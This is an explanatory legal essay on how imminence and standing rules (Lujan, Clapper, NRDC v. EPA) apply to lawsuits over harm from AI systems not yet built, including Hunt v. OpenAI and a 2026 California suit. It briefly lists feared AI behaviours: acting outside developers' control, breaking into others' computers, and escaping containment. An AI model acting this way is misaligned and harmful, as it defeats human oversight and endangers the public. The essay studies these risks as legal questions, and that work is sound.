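# Imminent-harm requirements in law and the risks of AI systems not yet built

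## What does "imminent harm" mean in law, and why is it required?

Many legal rules allow a court, regulator or state to act against a future harm only when the harm is near or close to certain. Lawyers call this requirement imminence. It appears in the rules on who may sue, on what a judge may forbid before anyone is hurt, on self-defense, and on the use of force between states.

Suppose a man has packed dynamite under a tree stump at the edge of his land and plans to light the fuse this afternoon. His neighbor, whose children play twenty yards away, asks a judge to stop him. Now suppose a company announces that within some years it will build a machine more intelligent than any person, and someone who believes such a machine could kill everybody asks a judge to stop the company. The neighbor has an easy case, and few lawyers would object that the harm hasn't happened yet. The second plaintiff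 has a very hard case, even if the judge finds the fear reasonable. The size of the harm cannot explain the difference, since the second plaintiff fears a far larger harm.

### Four properties behind one word

"Imminent" and its usual companion "concrete" cover four properties of a harm without separating them: how probable it is, how soon it would happen, how specific it is (who would be hurt, and how), and whether there will be a later chance to act. In the dynamite example, someone will probably be injured soon, anyone can say who is in danger and from what, and a judge who does nothing today will get no later chance to act.

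Dictionary definitions of "imminent" do not separate how soon an event will happen from how likely it is. *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* (Lubell, 2014), a study of self-defense between states, compared three. Oxford's "about to happen" sounds definite, Cambridge's "likely to happen very soon" leaves open that the event may never happen, and Merriam-Webster's "ready to take place" specifies neither a time nor a likelihood. *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (O'Meara, 2022) found no authoritative legal definition of an imminent armed attack, although governments regularly use the term to judge one another's military strikes.

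How likely a harm is and how soon it would occur can vary independently. Drums of solvent buried above an aquifer may be certain to poison a town's wells, but only in forty years. A tanker of chlorine crossing the same town tomorrow could overturn and gas a street, but almost certainly will not. Calling only one of these harms imminent means deciding whether probability or nearness in time matters more.

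Courts have differed on whether a harm can be imminent if it is certain but not immediate. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled on a dam project on the Danube. It accepted, in a passage Lubell quotes, that a peril could count as imminent "however far off it might be" if the evidence showed that its distance made it no less certain. An Alaska appeals court took the opposite view in *Ha v. State* in 1995. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) recounts the case. A man named Buu assaulted Ha, came back with a hammer and, by Ha's account, shouted that he would kill him. The next morning Ha went looking for Buu and shot him in the back. The court refused to let the jury consider self-defense, because an inevitable harm is not the same as an imminent one.

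The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. As Lubell points out, the Danube case did not concern the use of force, and scientists can test a forecast about a river in a way that nobody can test a forecast about an enemy's intentions. A distant harm may therefore count as imminent if it is certain, provided that the forecast rests on good science and nobody proposes to use force.

A threat can lack specificity but have the other properties of imminence. For example, a security service may learn from a good source that someone will bomb a city this week, but not who, where or how. Lubell holds that a threat this vague is not imminent, and that a state that wants to use force against it must therefore give up either its claim of self-defense or the imminence requirement.

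Lawyers most often overlook the last of the four, the lack of a later chance to prevent the harm, and Allhoff isolates it with two imaginary cases. In the first, Albert is hiking in a remote area when his enemy Bertha moves to push him into a pit. The fall will not hurt him, but he cannot climb out and will die of exposure about two days later. He has a pistol and can shoot her before she pushes him. Because a reader may suspect that another hiker would come along, the second case involves a tethered astronaut with two days of life support, whose colleague is about to unfasten the tether. In both cases death is two days away, but the victim can prevent it only now. Allhoff thinks both victims may shoot. He allows that others could call the threat imminent even though the death is not, which shifts the argument to which event has to be near. The law on force between states has a similar idea,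 the last window of opportunity, under which a threat is imminent once waiting any longer would remove the chance to stop it.

Harm can also be imminent when force isn't needed to prevent it. Allhoff describes a Florida taxi driver who shot a man advancing on him with a knife. The attack was seconds away, but the driver was sitting at the wheel and could have driven off.

### Reasons for making people wait

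The simplest reason to wait is that forecasts improve. An enemy may lose interest, move away or turn out to have been bluffing, in which case early force would have been unnecessary. Courts worry about this most when the only evidence is what someone said. In *State v. Schroeder* (1978), another of Allhoff's cases, a Nebraska prisoner stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened him before going to bed. The state's supreme court saw a real danger in any rule that would permit deadly preventive attacks based on threats alone. A dissenting judge answered that nobody could expect the prisoner to lie awake every night until the attack came. Both views have merit, because waiting produces better evidence but leaves the person who waits at risk.

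Waiting also leaves time to try something milder than force. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, ties imminence to the idea that private people may use force only where institutions cannot protect them. Someone who faces an attack in a month can go to the police, who could not help if the attack were a second away. Allhoff accepts this but argues that imminence is only a proxy for necessity. Distant threats can usually be avoided in other ways, so a court that checks whether the threat was near will usually catch needless force. Where a defender has no other way out, Allhoff would drop the imminence requirement. O'Meara finds that the looser notion of imminence favored by some states likewise amounts to a test of necessity. Bakircioglu denies that imminence is merely a proxy. If Allhoff is right, someone who can prove that there will be no later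 chance to prevent the harm need not prove that the harm is close.

The best argument that imminence matters in its own right is about liberty, and it comes from Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* (2004). The state may punish someone only if a guilty mind is accompanied by an outward act, which criminal lawyers call the *actus reus*. Ferzan argues that imminence plays the same role for aggression, by separating people who have begun to attack from people who merely might. Her test case, which she credits to Larry Alexander and which Allhoff reproduces, involves two armed friends, A and B. B is sleeping with A's wife. A is jealous, hot-tempered and a much faster shot, so B expects to die the day A finds out. A suspects nothing and has planned nothing. The question is whether B may kill A now.

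Ferzan says no. Allhoff first replies that B could leave the state or ask for police protection, so the killing is not necessary. But if B has no such alternatives, as the example requires, Allhoff accepts that B may shoot. This position is consistent but hard to accept, because A would lose his life over something he has never thought of doing. The same worry arises politically between states. O'Meara notes that a right to strike at threats that may never materialize would give militarily powerful countries great freedom to attack others and call it defense.

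These arguments come from the law of self-defense, where people act without asking a judge, and they apply only partly to lawsuits. A plaintiff who asks for a court order has already gone to the institution that Bakircioglu wants people to use. If a judge wrongly restrains a company, it can appeal, but Buu could not. Still, a court order is coercive, it may restrain someone who has done nothing wrong, and a judge's forecasts are no better than the evidence behind them.

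Courts also require imminent harm because they hold that elected bodies should make policy. In the United States, a plaintiff in federal court must show standing, which is roughly a personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court turned away conservation groups that lacked such an injury and said that vindicating the public interest was a job for Congress and the president. According to the account of the case by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, also titled *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the Court had first explicitly linked standing to the separation of powers in *Allen v. Wright* (1984). The Court made the link again in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a challenge to a surveillance law, where the majority said that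 standing helps keep judges from taking over the powers of the elected branches.

The reasoning is that a near harm to a particular person resembles an ordinary dispute, with two sides and a result that binds them. A remote danger spread over the whole population calls for trade-offs between safety, cost and other people's freedom. On this view, legislators should make those trade-offs because voters can remove them if they choose badly. This argument is about who should act, so it gives a legislature no reason to wait.

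### How a case reaches a judge

A civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which states what the defendant did or is about to do, which law that breaks, and what the plaintiff wants. The defendant usually responds by asking the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, by arguing that no important fact is in dispute. If neither side gets summary judgment, the case goes to trial, and the loser may appeal.

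*Lujan* gives the standard account of how the proof of injury required of a plaintiff increases as a case proceeds. On a motion to dismiss, general allegations of injury may be enough, because the judge presumes that specific facts support them. At summary judgment, the plaintiff must produce those facts in sworn statements or other evidence. At trial, the evidence must hold up against the other side's. A claim about future harm can therefore survive a motion to dismiss on general allegations but fail at summary judgment for lack of specific facts. The groups in *Lujan* lost at summary judgment. Two of their members had sworn that they meant to return to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where they hoped to see animals threatened by American-funded projects. The Court held that "some day" intentions, without concrete plans or a date, did not show an imminent injury.

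Whether a plaintiff must show imminent harm depends partly on the remedy they seek. Damages are money for a harm that has already happened, so imminence is rarely an issue. A declaration is a court's statement of what the law is between the parties. An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys risks fines or jail. A plaintiff who wants to prevent harm from dynamite or an AI system would seek an injunction. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* wanted both a declaration that the surveillance law was unconstitutional and a permanent injunction against its use. Because a full case can take years, a judge may also grant a preliminary injunction, which preserves the existing situation until the case is decided. The plaintiff must usually show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later could not repair.

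The rules depend on which body is acting. US federal courts may hear only what Article III of the Constitution calls "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court derives the standing test from those words. State courts follow their own constitutions and need not use the federal test. They also hear most claims like the dynamite one, in which one private party says that another is endangering health or property. A regulator doesn't need an injured plaintiff. It acts under a statute, which sets how much evidence of danger it must have, and it can write rules for a whole industry, though the industry can then challenge them in court. The International Court of Justice decides cases only between states that have accepted its authority, and human rights courts and committees hear complaints from individuals against governments, so a private company cannot be sued before any of them.

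So far, American judges have mostly seen AI in familiar kinds of disputes. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson, Pang and colleagues, 2026) collected 559 federal opinions, dated between 2006 and April 2026, in which AI was central to the argument. Intellectual property was the largest category, at about 29 percent. The researchers began with a list of policy problems and found no litigation on one of them, the safety and certification of AI systems. After comparing the opinions with a public database of AI incidents, they concluded that results depended less on where AI had done harm than on which harms existing statutes recognize. The sample excludes state courts and cases without a written federal opinion, so it would miss suits filed recently or settled early. Still, it suggests that a claim about a future AI system would look unfamiliar to a federal judge.

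### Harm from a system that nobody has built

An unbuilt system here means an AI system that does not yet exist but that a developer is building or says it intends to build. Harm from an unbuilt system means harm the finished system would do, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by acting outside its developers' control. It does not include the side effects of building the system. A family kept awake by data center noise, or a novelist whose books were used as training data without permission, has an ordinary present injury that does not depend on what the finished system does.

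Every part of the test is hard to apply to an AI system that has not been built. An engineer can dig up a leaking drum and measure the flow toward the wells, but nobody can inspect an unbuilt system, so a plaintiff who fears one must argue from the behavior of weaker systems, from theory, and from the developer's announcements. Experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The International Court of Justice left open the possibility that a distant harm could count as imminent if it were certain enough, but plaintiffs can therefore make little use of that argument for now.

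The harm also does not single anyone out. The Court in *Lujan* defined a "particularized" injury as one that affects the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way". Death is a very personal injury, but a plaintiff who fears that everyone will die is in the same position as every other person alive. That plaintiff's interest looks much like the general public interest that the Court left to Congress.

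The last window of opportunity is also hard to locate. Lubell asked whether, for weapons of mass destruction, the window closes when an enemy acquires them, when it plans to use them, or at the last moment when an attack could still destroy them. For an AI system, the possible closing points include the start of training, the end of training, and release to the public. The answer depends on when the system could first do serious damage, which is one of the things experts dispute.

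Courts can safely make most plaintiffs wait, because a plaintiff who turns out to have been right can come back for damages. Coming back requires a living plaintiff, a solvent defendant and a working court. In the worst cases people fear from AI, there would be none of these, so only a suit brought beforehand could help. In *Clapper*, the plaintiffs argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. The majority disputed this, and added that even if it were true, it would be no reason to let them sue.

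## Can a person sue in a US federal court over an AI catastrophe that has not happened?

Federal law does not forbid a suit over a future catastrophe, but the plaintiff must establish standing before a judge will consider how dangerous the defendant's system is. Many plaintiffs fail at this step. In *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, a Law360 article for the legal profession, attorneys were doubtful about such suits.

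Under the test the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Lujan*, a plaintiff needs a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent (an "injury in fact") and must meet two further requirements. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, not to the independent choices of someone who is not in court. Even if the injury is certain and terrible, it must also be likely, not merely speculative, that the order the plaintiff wants would prevent or repair it ("redressability").

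The groups in *Lujan* lost because their members had no firm travel plans, but four of the justices would also have ruled against them on redressability. American agencies supplied only part of the money for the foreign projects, less than a tenth for one in Sri Lanka, and the four justices saw no reason to think the projects would stop without it. A suit against one AI developer among several has the same problem, because stopping that developer might not prevent the harm. The Court also required the groups to show that some member would suffer directly, apart from that member's special interest in the subject. Studying AI risk for twenty years would therefore not, by itself, bring a researcher closer to standing.

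### How probable the injury must be

*Lujan* left open how probable an "imminent" injury has to be. The U.S. Supreme Court set a strict standard in *Clapper* (2013), a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government would intercept their calls and emails with people abroad. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", not merely possible. The majority said the plaintiffs would be harmed only if the government targeted their contacts, used the disputed law rather than another power, persuaded a special court to approve, succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations among them.

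If each of the five steps were 80 percent likely, given the steps before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. The majority did not assign probabilities to the steps, and it is hard to tell from the opinion how probable the whole chain would have had to be.

Some of the plaintiffs in *Clapper* argued that they also had a present injury, because they were already spending money to keep their conversations private. The majority answered that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear of a harm that is not certainly impending. Someone who buys a farm in New Zealand to escape an AI catastrophe and then sues to recover the price would lack standing for the same reason.

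But the majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had not always demanded literal certainty, and that in some earlier cases it had accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand's law review note on *Clapper*, uses that footnote as the basis for a test in which courts would judge a risk by its expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 percent chance of losing $1,000,000 would then count the same as a 50 percent chance of losing $20,000. This test would help a plaintiff who fears a catastrophe, but courts have not adopted it as the general rule.

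A year later the Court moved the footnote's wording into the main text of an opinion. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) involved an anti-abortion group that feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The justices held unanimously that a future injury may suffice if it is certainly impending *or* if there is a substantial risk of it. The group had good evidence of that risk because state officials had already acted on a complaint against it under the same law. The case therefore confirms that a substantial risk can suffice, but it doesn't establish how small a risk can still count as substantial.

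Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the answer depends on the remedy sought. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the misleading alerts on the remaining 6,332 stayed in its files. The Court allowed only the first group to sue for damages. For the others, the risk that a lender might see the alert had not materialized, and such a risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages. The majority added that a person exposed to a future harm may still seek an injunction if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

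Suppose a developer trains an AI system that has a real chance of killing thousands of people, and by luck it kills nobody. Someone it could have killed might have had standing to seek an injunction beforehand, but could not collect damages afterwards merely for having been at risk. The Supreme Court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as a separate injury.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion and did not prescribe the drug mifepristone challenged federal decisions that made it easier to get. They predicted that other doctors' patients would suffer complications and come to their emergency rooms, where they would have to act against their consciences. The Court found this too speculative, partly because federal law already allowed them to refuse. It also rejected the argument of medical associations in the case that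 the money they had spent studying and opposing the drug was an injury. AI safety organizations could not count their own spending on research and campaigns as an injury either.

Between 2013 and 2024, the Court used "certainly impending", "substantial risk", "sufficiently imminent and substantial" and "sufficient likelihood", and gave no figure for any of them. Lower courts, unsurprisingly, vary. *Smoke and Mirrors*, a comment in the UCLA Law Review, finds that they are erratic in the evidence of future injury they demand and unpredictable in how they describe the steps between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The description matters a good deal for AI, because one judge could see two steps (a company builds a system, and the system kills people) while another could divide the same events into fifteen and call the harm speculative.

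A judge has already applied the looser wording to an existing AI product. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024), Judge Colleen McMahon denied news publishers an injunction against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2024 because they had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word. McMahon thought such copying was unlikely for any particular article, given the enormous amount of text in the training data.

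The publishers appealed. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Raw Story Media*, from the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists one of their questions as whether they should have been able to obtain evidence from OpenAI about how it had disseminated their articles. Someone suing over a future catastrophe would face a worse version of this problem, because the developer holds the test results that would show how large the risk is, and a plaintiff can usually demand them only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

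### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, spent two years trying to interest state legislators in an Office of AI Safety. He writes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the proposals died soon after they were introduced and that he felt he had run out of options. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself.

Hunt brought five claims under Hawaii law: public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares), violation of the public trust doctrine (which protects the state's natural resources), defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. He asked the court to bar OpenAI's products and services from Hawaii until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. In the magazine, he called this a pause and listed what he wanted, including a return to OpenAI's earlier promise to devote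 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research.

The order would have addressed some of his fears better than others. It could have reduced AI-written misinformation in Honolulu, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from training a more capable system on the mainland. A catastrophe that began there could have reached Hawaii even if nobody in the state could buy ChatGPT.

OpenAI asked the judge in June to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that Hunt had no sufficient injury, that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that AI policy was a political question for Congress and the president.

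Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted the motion in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on September 17, 2025. Her order addresses injury first, quoting eight passages of the complaint and emphasizing the words "could", "may", "might" and "potential". The complaint alleged, for example, that professional jobs *could* face disruption and that AI systems *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She held that these allegations were bare conclusions resting on the kind of attenuated chain the Supreme Court had rejected in *Clapper*, and that the economic and social harms were too general to be concrete.

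The passages that Otake quoted gave no estimate of the size of the risk and no facts from which she could have made one. Hunt could not have solved this by writing "will" instead of "could", because judges need not accept unsupported conclusions, however confident, even on a motion to dismiss. An honest forecast of an uncertain event also has to contain a word like "may".

Otake relied on "certainly impending" and did not discuss "substantial risk". Hunt would probably have lost under either wording. More importantly, none of the eight passages concerned mass death. Elsewhere in the complaint, Hunt described AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders warning of extreme danger, but the injuries Otake weighed were to jobs, tourism, language, defense infrastructure, public information and social equality. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat a careful complaint about extinction.

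Hunt also had not shown that the harms would affect him personally. He argued that his expertise in AI safety and years of advocacy set him apart, and cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he read as giving standing to people with such a record. Otake replied that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. She cited a 1988 appeals ruling in which a plaintiff's claimed computer expertise had not been enough. Expertise may make someone a good witness about a danger without making them more likely to be injured by it.

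She also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. That judge acknowledged that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

On redressability, OpenAI pointed out that other companies offered comparable systems in Hawaii and would continue to do so. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market, and that under *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) an order against a major contributor to a problem is enough even if others continue. In that case, Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the Supreme Court found standing although nobody could say how much regulation would reduce warming. Otake distinguished the case because Congress had authorized that type of challenge.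 A plaintiff whom Congress has given a procedural right can sue without meeting all the usual standards for redressability and immediacy, but no statute gave Hunt such a right.

Otake thought Hunt could "conceivably" plead a proper injury, and gave him until October 8 to amend four of his five claims. She permanently dismissed the fifth, a public trust claim, because that doctrine binds the state and its agencies, not private companies. Hunt needed permission to add parties, which made it harder for him to answer the point about other developers by suing them too. Because the case failed on standing, Otake did not decide whether AI policy was a political question.

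Hunt amended his complaint, and on October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond to it and to his request for an immediate injunction, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that OpenAI argued that potential future harms were still not an injury and that an order against OpenAI alone would not prevent them. The legal press has reported no later step, and it is unclear whether the amended complaint survived.

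The same federal court has since dismissed even a suit by the United States for lack of standing, in *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026). The United States sued Hawaii on April 30, 2025 to stop it from suing fossil fuel companies over climate change, and Hawaii sued the companies the next day. The law firm Jones Day, in *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026), explains that the government had predicted an attempt to regulate emissions, but the court read Hawaii's claims as being about deceptive marketing. The government had correctly predicted that Hawaii would sue, but it could not show that Hawaii's suit would injure it.

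### A risk of 1 in 200,000

At least one federal appeals court has accepted a very small risk as an injury. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule that let growers continue to use methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The lifetime risk that the rule would give any one person skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, however, and the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule. An association may sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, so the group had standing. (It went on to lose the case on other grounds.)

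If the group had 490,000 members, the expected number of cancers was 490,000 ÷ 200,000, or about 2.5. If the members' risks were independent, the chance that nobody would get cancer was (1 − 1/200,000)^490,000, or about 9 percent, so the chance of at least one case was about 91 percent.

Now suppose that a single event, with a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening, would injure all 490,000 members if it happened and none if it did not. Each member's risk would still be 1 in 200,000, and the expected number of injuries would still be about 2.5 (490,000 divided by 200,000). But the chance that anyone gets hurt would drop from 91 percent to 1 in 200,000, and it would stay there even if the group enrolled the entire country.

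An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be an event of this second kind. If a planned system had, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of causing one, each person's risk would be 2,000 times the risk in the methyl bromide case, and the expected number of deaths in a group of 490,000 would be 4,900. But the chance that at least one member dies would be only 1 percent, compared with 91 percent for skin cancer. The AI plaintiffs would therefore have a much stronger case if the judge looked at individual risk or expected injuries, but a much weaker one if the judge looked at the chance that anyone in the group is harmed.

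No court has decided which measure applies to an all-or-nothing event. The judges in *NRDC* expressly declined to say whether a quantitative approach was right at all.

Measuring the chance of at least one injury fits the words "certainly impending", since in a large enough group someone is almost certain to get cancer, even if nobody can say who. It also favors risks that scientists can estimate from many similar cases. But it gives strange results. If one factory is certain to fatally poison one resident of a town of 10,000, and another has a 1 percent chance of exploding and killing them all, a typical resident is a hundred times more likely to die from the second. Yet on this measure the case against the first factory is stronger, because it is certain to injure someone.

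Counting expected injuries across the whole population avoids that result but would let almost anyone sue. A plaintiff could claim that a new toaster had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world, multiply that by eight billion people, and get eight expected deaths. Sand's expected-value approach would be open to the same abuse if judges counted harm to everyone.

The better measure is probably the plaintiff's own probability of injury, weighted by how bad the injury would be for that plaintiff. This fits *Lujan*'s requirement of a personal stake. On this measure, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is trivial however many people share it, and a 1 percent chance is serious even if everyone else would die at the same moment. One drawback is that the skin cancer risk in *NRDC* would look very small if measured separately for each member.

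The Supreme Court has cast doubt on the way the group in *NRDC* won. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), five justices held that environmental groups had to identify a particular member who would suffer harm and could not rely on the statistical likelihood that some of their many members would. The majority allowed an exception where the challenged activity affects every member, as an event that killed everybody would. An organization suing over the risk of extinction could also name any of its members, so the ruling is a bigger problem for a suit about skin cancer, which would affect only some of them.

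### Low odds, shared harm and several developers

Hunt's complaint failed because the alleged injury was not sufficiently likely, it was not personal to Hunt, and there was no effective remedy. These are separate problems, and a plaintiff can solve one without making any progress on the others. People who discuss AI lawsuits tend to treat them as a single objection, that the danger is too speculative.

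For AI, an unknown probability of harm is a greater difficulty than a low one. The risk in *NRDC* was tiny, but scientists could calculate it from the chemistry of ozone and the known effects of ultraviolet light. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI may be thousands of times higher, but nobody has a comparable method for checking them. General warnings from the industry do not solve this problem. Otake noted that OpenAI did not seem to dispute that AI carries certain risks, but this did not help Hunt, because admitting that a technology is dangerous does not establish how likely one company's next system is to cause harm.

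Disagreement among experts would not necessarily defeat the suit, however. If credible estimates for a given system ranged from 1 percent to 50 percent, a judge could find the risk substantial without choosing between them, by deciding that even a 1 percent risk of death is substantial. The hard part for the plaintiff would be showing that even the lowest estimate rests on more than intuition.

A danger is no less likely to hurt someone because everyone else faces it too. The Supreme Court has recognized since at least 1973 that people can have standing to sue over a widely shared injury. It observed in *United States v. SCRAP* that otherwise nobody could challenge the most harmful government actions. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it explained that the objection is to abstract grievances, such as a citizen's wish to see the law obeyed. Many people can have a concrete injury at once, as the victims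 of a mass poisoning do.

These cases cast doubt on Otake's criticism that Hunt had not shown AI would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. If she meant that a plaintiff must always suffer differently from the neighbors, she asked for more than these cases do. Her stronger criticism was that he described harms to the state's economy and culture without saying that he would be harmed himself. A plaintiff who alleges a substantial risk of their own death from a particular system would not have that problem.

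When several developers are building dangerous systems, an order against one of them would remove only part of the risk. Suppose five companies are each building a system with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. Stopping one company would lower it to about 3.9 percent, a reduction of roughly a fifth. That looks like a real benefit, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* supports counting it. The majority reasoned that cutting emissions from American cars would slow warming whatever other countries did, and that a government need not solve a whole problem at once. Otake was right that Congress had authorized that suit, and the Court also gave weight to Massachusetts being a state. But the argument for partial remedies makes sense without either fact, and a plaintiff with better evidence than Hunt's could still make it.

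Every ton of carbon dioxide that cars don't emit reduces warming a little, but stopping one AI developer may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If the danger comes from the first system to pass some level of ability, and four rivals are close behind the leader, stopping the leader may only delay the catastrophe and change which company causes it. It could even raise the risk, if the leader was the most careful of the five. The plaintiff would have to offer evidence about the competitors as well as the defendant, or argue that even a delay is worth having because it gives others time to make the technology safer.

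The obvious response is to sue all the leading developers together. A coalition of online safety and consumer groups did this in November 2026, when it sued five AI companies to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Even an order against every American developer would leave companies abroad free to continue. People who asked an American court to stop a particle collider near Geneva had met the same limit. A plaintiff in federal court would need to show that the foreign systems were less dangerous, or far enough behind for the order to matter.

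## Do state courts and state attorneys general have an easier path?

Getting a case heard is easier in state court than in federal court, and easiest for a state attorney general. The standing test that ended Hunt's first complaint comes from Article III, which limits only the federal courts. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Taxpayers and a teachers' association had challenged Arizona's mineral leases and won in the Arizona courts. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place, even though the challengers would have lacked standing in a federal trial court.

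The mining companies in that case could still appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court, because the Arizona ruling had injured *them*. An AI developer under a state court's order could do the same if it had an argument based on federal law.

Each state has its own limits on who may sue. Texas courts use a test close to the federal one. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that the state constitution does not require plaintiffs to show an injury in fact when a statute authorizes their suit. A plaintiff who fears an unbuilt system therefore has some choice of which state's rules apply, provided that the developer does enough business in the chosen state to be sued there.

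An attorney general can usually sue without having been injured personally, because the state has an interest in people obeying its laws and the legislature has authorized the attorney general to enforce them. The Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI addresses this in one paragraph, citing the office's authority to enforce the state's consumer protection act "in the public interest" and its finding that the suit serves that interest. Florida's act also lets the office seek an injunction before a violation has happened, against someone who is "likely to violate" the act.

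### Lost money or property

Private plaintiffs have a harder time, even in California, whose Unfair Competition Law is unusually broad. *California’s Unfair Competition Law and Consumers Legal Remedies Act 2025 Annual Overview* (2026), by Steptoe, a law firm that defends companies, counts it among the most significant state consumer protection statutes. The law forbids any "unlawful" or "unfair" business practice, and a judge may enjoin anyone who engages in one or "proposes to engage" in one. The phrase "proposes to engage" fits a complaint about a system that a company has announced but not built.

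Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from thousands of small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury in fact and have "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. The limit does not apply to the attorney general, district attorneys and certain city attorneys. The San Francisco city attorney could file the same complaint against the AI companies that the nonprofits filed, without having to show an injury or a loss.

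To meet the requirement, a nonprofit must show a loss of its own, not just losses to its members. The California Supreme Court ruled this in 2009, in a case about a transit workers' union, so the approach the Natural Resources Defense Council took in its pesticide case would not work under this statute.

An organization may be able to count staff pay as its loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to a health insurer's policy of penalizing doctors who sent patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, and the California Supreme Court held that diverting paid time in this way could count as lost money. The organization must have been pursuing a genuine mission before the dispute began, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

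Federal law is now much stricter. Neither the plaintiffs in *Clapper* nor the medical associations in the 2024 mifepristone case could count their own spending as an injury. The defendants will probably ask California's judges to follow the 2024 ruling, because Proposition 64 borrowed the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law and the 2023 decision relied partly on federal cases that the Supreme Court has since read narrowly. But California's courts have final authority to interpret a California statute, and for now the 2023 decision binds every trial judge in the state.

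If the payroll argument works, the plaintiff can start by proving a loss that has already happened, and the court doesn't need to decide at that stage whether a catastrophe is near. The danger comes up later, when the judge considers whether the practice is unlawful and what order would be appropriate.

### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

Four nonprofits took this route when they sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. The plaintiffs in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two entities belonging to SpaceX. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey, but here he represents private groups and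 has to satisfy Proposition 64 like any other private lawyer.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the complaint alleges that Irreplaceable moved resources from its other work to deal with the risks of AI. This allegation seems meant to fit the 2023 decision. At least part of the danger is already occurring, which should help, because an organization can more easily show that it had to respond to actual break-ins than to a forecast. The defendants will probably ask whether AI risk was part of Irreplaceable's mission before the dispute or whether the group took it up in order to sue.

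The complaint calls five practices unlawful, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence (artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence)
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
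- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer may be unable to contain

Some of these already happen and some may never happen, and the complaint asks the court to treat them all as present business practices.

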